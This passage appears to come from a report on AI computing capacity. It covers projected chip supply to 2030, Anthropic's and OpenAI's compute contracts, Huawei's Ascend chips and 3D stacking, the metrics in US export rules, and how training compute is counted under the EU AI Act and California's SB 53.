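The supply figures suggest that this pace continued in 2026. Growing 3.3-fold from about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 would mean adding 46 million in a year. If the industry made 15 million accelerators, a fifth of them Rubins and the rest similar to Blackwell, it would add 42 million H100e by Rubin's BF16 rating or 56 million by its FP8 rating.

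Whether the trend can continue depends partly on TSMC. In January it forecast that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow by a little over 55% a year for five years. In July its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said growth would be stronger, but gave no new number. He expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030, though he wasn't sure whether it would dip before then.

Converting forecast revenue into compute requires an assumption about how much faster each generation of chips becomes. Between the B200 and Rubin, about two years apart, the speed per GPU rose 1.3-fold a year in BF16 and twofold a year in FP8. Combined with TSMC's January forecast, these rates mean that compute would grow 2.1-fold a year in BF16 or 3.1-fold in FP8. The table applies these growth rates and Epoch AI's to a starting point of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025.

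| Growth a year | Basis | End of 2028, billion H100e | End of 2030, billion H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | TSMC's forecast, BF16 speeds | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2.7 times | low end of Epoch AI's interval | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| 3.1 times | TSMC's forecast, FP8 speeds | 0.6 | 5.7 |
| 3.3 times | Epoch AI's central estimate | 0.7 | 7.8 |
| 4.1 times | high end of Epoch AI's interval | 1.4 | 23 |

The estimates for 2030 differ by a factor of almost 30, so small differences in the growth rate matter more than the choice between GPUs and specialised chips. The lower rows look unrealistic by 2030. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that 15 million H100e needed over 10 gigawatts. At that rate, 7.8 billion H100e would need about 5,200 gigawatts, more than the world's average electricity use today. Even if chips became ten times as efficient, they would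 need more power than the United States now uses on average.

Epoch AI also projects that the number of notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations will rise from 10 by 2026 to over 200 by 2030. The projection is based on investment and how developers divide their compute, and it assumes that the chips will be available to buy.

The supply of compute could plausibly grow around threefold a year through 2027, because TSMC is expanding packaging quickly and Rubin chips do arithmetic faster. After that, limited supplies of memory and N3 wafers will probably slow growth unless the new factories open on time. Growth of two- to threefold a year from 2028 to 2030 would require chips to keep improving at about the rate they did between Blackwell and Rubin.

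## Who gets the compute

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google had the most, the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100s, with almost 4 million of that from TPUs. Most of the other four companies' compute came from Nvidia chips.

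### Owning compute and using it

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab use part of their parent companies' hardware. At the end of 2025, the five largest frontier developers used 6.1 million H100e, about 30% of all the AI compute that chipmakers had sold. Their share of the compute already running was probably larger, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* still puts it at under half.

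A frontier developer can increase its compute faster than the industry by outbidding other users. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's total was growing about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts

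A developer that uses only GPUs depends on Nvidia's prices, but it can rent Nvidia's chips from many companies. Using TPUs or Trainium reduces that dependence but makes the developer rely more on Google or Amazon, which also build competing models.

Anthropic has signed the largest known contracts for specialised chips. Its *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* (2025) announced a deal in October 2025 for up to one million TPUs, with well over a gigawatt due in 2026. In April 2026 it added "multiple gigawatts" of TPUs from 2027 (Anthropic, 2026), which Quartz (2026) puts at about 3.5 gigawatts. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* describes another deal, for up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium.

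Anthropic's IPO prospectus gives the prices. The table uses the figures in the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| Chips | Supplier | Amount, $ billion | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPUs (leased) | Broadcom | about 161 | five-year leases, starting in 2026 and 2027 | only after a default |
| TPUs (cloud) | Google | at least 114.5 | to July 2033 | only if Google breaks the contract |
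| More TPUs | Google and others | 125 to 150, estimated | delivered 2028 to 2031 | not stated |
| Trainium and other Amazon cloud services | Amazon | at least 110 | to April 2036 | only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Nvidia GPUs | SpaceXAI | up to 120.5 | into 2029 | yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Nvidia GPUs | Microsoft, Nscale, Lambda | about 131 | to 2033 or 2034 | in limited cases |
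| AMD GPUs | AMD | over 20 | from 2027 | only if AMD breaks the contract |

TPUs make up about half of the total by dollar value and Nvidia GPUs about a third. Their shares of compute may differ because cloud contracts also cover buildings and electricity. Much of the compute will probably go to training. Anthropic spent at least two-thirds of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 on training, research and its own use of Claude.

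Anthropic later raised the total to $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). About $70.7 billion of this is due in the year to September 2027. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* reports that Anthropic's published totals leave out the AMD deal and the TPUs due from 2028, because neither has a fixed price.

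Anthropic's leases on TPUs, which are specialised AI chips, have stricter terms than its GPU rental but give it a more secure supply. Neither Anthropic nor Broadcom can cancel the TPU leases unless the other defaults, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. SpaceXAI, which makes the rival Grok models, can withdraw the Nvidia GPUs it rents to Anthropic with 90 days' notice, so renting GPUs can also leave a developer dependent on a competitor.

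Lenders see TPUs as riskier than GPUs because fewer companies could take over the chips if Anthropic stopped paying. To reassure the lenders in a $63 billion deal, Broadcom promised to make up the difference if the equipment sold for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If Anthropic owed $10 billion and the chips sold for $4 billion, Broadcom would pay $3.25 billion and the lenders would lose $2.75 billion.

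Suppliers of both kinds of chip also finance Anthropic. Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to buy shares alongside the November listing, and AMD has committed up to $5 billion. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its investors, suppliers, distributors and competitors at once, and that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. Anthropic is responding by renting data centre space and leasing chips directly, a strategy that UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* calls Anthropic Direct. This reduces its reliance on Google's cloud but not on Google's chip designs.

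In October 2025 OpenAI announced plans for 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs, and AMD gave it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares as it installs the GPUs. A week later OpenAI announced 10 gigawatts of chips of its own design, which Broadcom will help to build and install by the end of 2029. In February 2026 it agreed to use about 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, and Amazon invested in OpenAI at the same time. These plans add up to about 18 gigawatts, more than nine times OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. They are less certain than Anthropic's fixed commitments, and Broadcom expects to deliver only a little over 5 of its 10 gigawatts by the end of 2028.

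OpenAI's own chip should give it the most independence, since no competitor designs it. But OpenAI built the first version to run models, so OpenAI will still need chips from Nvidia, AMD or Amazon for training.

### China as a test of specialised design

Chinese developers can't freely buy the best GPUs, and China's chipmakers can't use the most advanced manufacturing processes. Huawei's Ascend chips should be a good test of whether specialised design can make up for older manufacturing processes.

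Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or compute rented abroad. Huawei supplies a growing share of that. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s.

Huawei's current Ascend 950 does 1 petaFLOP/s in FP8, half as much as the H100 from 2022. Its logic dies are about 400 square millimetres, down from 665 in its predecessor, the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them to improve yield. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, while the 950 depends on SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry.

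Huawei has specialised its chips to conserve scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM). One version of the 950 uses cheaper, slower memory for prefill, and the other uses HBM for work that needs more bandwidth. Huawei also connects many weak chips into one system. Its next pod will link 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, but chips at opposite ends of the pod will have to share slower connections.

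Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest. It has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists the site at 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts, or about 480 H100e per megawatt. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Colossus 2 uses about 946 megawatts, which works out at roughly 1,200 H100e per megawatt. Horinger, which uses Huawei's Ascend chips, therefore needs about two and a half times as much power for the same rated compute.

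Chinese developers run popular models on domestic chips and are starting to train on them, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but failed, even though Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is technically plausible.

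The cluster's rated capacity is plausible. Epoch AI's totals imply that an Ascend 910C is worth about 0.8 of an H100. If Meituan's accelerators matched the 910C, the cluster had the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s, compared with the 32,000 H100s Meta used for Llama 4 Behemoth in 2025. DeepSeek's failure suggests that software and reliability were the harder problems. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

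### Whether stacking gets round export controls

Stacking could partly make up for the lithography machines that US export controls keep out of China. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, and TSMC's N3P fits about 224 million. Two stacked SMIC layers would roughly match the transistor density of one TSMC layer.

Hybrid bonding tools are also easier to buy. Epoch AI finds that export controls don't cover most of the equipment, and Chinese companies have decades of experience in packaging. *Huawei Reveals Hybrid Bonding Process For The Kirin 2026’s 3D Stacking Design* (Sohail, 2026) calls hybrid bonding an excellent way round the limits of SMIC's 7-nanometre process.

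Huawei plans to present more of this work at ISSCC, a leading chip-design conference, in February 2027. IT之家 (2026) lists four Huawei papers on the draft programme:

- a phone processor that splits its logic blocks across bonded layers
- a stacked voltage regulator that saves 59 watts in an AI system
- a timing circuit for fast links between chips
- a custom HBM with 4,096 data lines and five wafers bonded together

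The HBM paper matters most for training, because memory is Huawei's tightest limit. The stack it describes has twice as many data lines as HBM4 and includes the memory controllers, which normally take up space on the processor. But its five layers will hold much less data than the 16 in the tallest HBM4 stacks. Because Huawei bonds whole wafers, if 90% of the dies on each wafer worked, only 59% of the stacks would work.

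Yield is a bigger problem for stacked logic. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone dies work. With the same density of flaws, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work, and little more than 1% of untested pairs. This is too pessimistic, because Huawei could test dies before bonding and use smaller ones. About 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies, like those in the Ascend 950, would work at that flaw density. SMIC's yields on large dies were already poor, as SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported, and phone chips earned more from the same wafers.

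Stacking doesn't make each transistor use less energy. A country with spare electricity can run inefficient chips in a large data centre, but stacking them makes their heat harder to remove.

The strongest objection is Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese manufacturers can supply to Huawei. Stacking computing dies would increase the need for HBM. Huawei has relied on imported HBM stockpiled before the controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out this year. Without imports, Huawei's compute output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

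Huawei doesn't plan a stacked Ascend until 2030, two years after Nvidia's Feynman. Epoch AI estimates that even if China expands HBM production much faster than expected, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia should make in 2028. Stacking could make Huawei's chips much better than its earlier ones, but it won't close the gap with Nvidia this decade.

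The controls could still help Huawei in one respect. Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips have more reason to fix Huawei's software, and their feedback would improve its later chips.

### How US export rules measure a chip

The US Commerce Department sets its limits for AI chips in an entry of its control list called 3A090. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits per number

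The H100 does about 990 trillion multiply-accumulate steps a second in FP8, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × 990 × 8, or about 15,800. Exporters need a licence to send China any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

Because a company could buy many small chips instead of one large one, the department also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls under the strictest controls if its density is at least 5.92. Since December 2024 the department has also controlled HBM sold on its own if its bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre.

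In January 2026 the department relaxed its policy on sales to China and began reviewing licence applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 became eligible for this review, and by April Nvidia was preparing to export it. The table applies those limits to chips whose specifications appear earlier.

| Chip | TPP | DRAM bandwidth, TB/s | Below both limits? |
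|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8.0 | no |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 19.2 to 22 | no |
| Google TPU v6e | 14,400 | 1.6 | yes |
| Google TPU 8t | 50,400 | 6.5 | no |
| Nvidia Groq LPU | 9,800 | no HBM | yes |

TPP is calculated the same way for GPUs and specialised chips, using only their rated arithmetic performance. It doesn't measure how much of that performance each chip reaches, so it can underrate a TPU that reaches more of its peak.

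The bandwidth limit has a larger gap because it covers DRAM but not an LPU's SRAM, which is over 30 times as fast as the H200's memory. An LPU could therefore stay within both limits and still be much faster than the H200 at decode, though it has too little memory to train large models.

Stacking doesn't help a chip avoid the TPP limit, because the exporter has to add up the processing performance of every layer. The area used to calculate performance density includes the logic dies in every layer that are made with modern three-dimensional transistors. Stacking two identical computing dies therefore leaves the density unchanged, although the stack does twice as much work as one die in the same footprint.

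Adding a cache layer can lower a chip's density. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 on 600 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, which is over the strict limit. With another 600 square millimetres of modern cache underneath, its density falls to 3.3 and it moves to a less strict category, although it would probably be faster. This doesn't help current training chips, because their TPP is well above 4,800, which puts them in the strict category at any density.

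Sales and rentals could matter more than these details. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies can also rent newer chips remotely, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that the US does not cap how much each customer can use.

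### Counting compute across kinds of chip

A mix of chips also makes it harder to tell how much compute a developer has. Epoch AI converts chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) by their FP8 speed. If a developer replaced 100,000 B300s with 100,000 Rubins, its compute by that measure would rise 3.5-fold, from 250,000 to about 880,000 H100e. But in Nvidia's MLPerf results, each Rubin trained DeepSeek-V3 only twice as fast as the GB300.

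Comparing Rubin with TPUs shows the same problem. Epoch AI counts Ironwood as 2.3 H100s, and Rubin trained DeepSeek-V3 about 2.4 times as fast per chip as Ironwood. That makes a Rubin worth about 5.5 H100s, not 8.8. As Rubin spreads, H100e totals will therefore overstate the training compute of developers that buy it, relative to that of developers that use TPUs.

Growth rates also depend on the measure used. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Ownership will also become harder to track as Broadcom sells TPUs to customers such as Anthropic. Epoch AI has so far counted all TPUs as Google's and will have to revisit this.

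Some laws regulate AI models according to how many operations developers used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶. Both count an FP4 operation the same as an FP16 one.

A developer that knows its own model can estimate its training compute by counting six operations per weight per token. The answer is about the same whether it trained on GPUs, TPUs or Trainium. An outsider has to work from the hardware. If a developer ran 50,000 Rubins for ten days at half their rated speed, they would do about 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations in BF16, just under California's threshold, or almost 4 × 10²⁶ in FP8. Guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025 accept either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30%, so a developer that works from its hardware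 has to use the rated speed for the number format it trained in.

If a developer did the main training run on TPU 8t but used TPU 8i to generate practice answers for reinforcement learning, an outsider who counted only the TPU 8t pod would underestimate the compute used to train the model.
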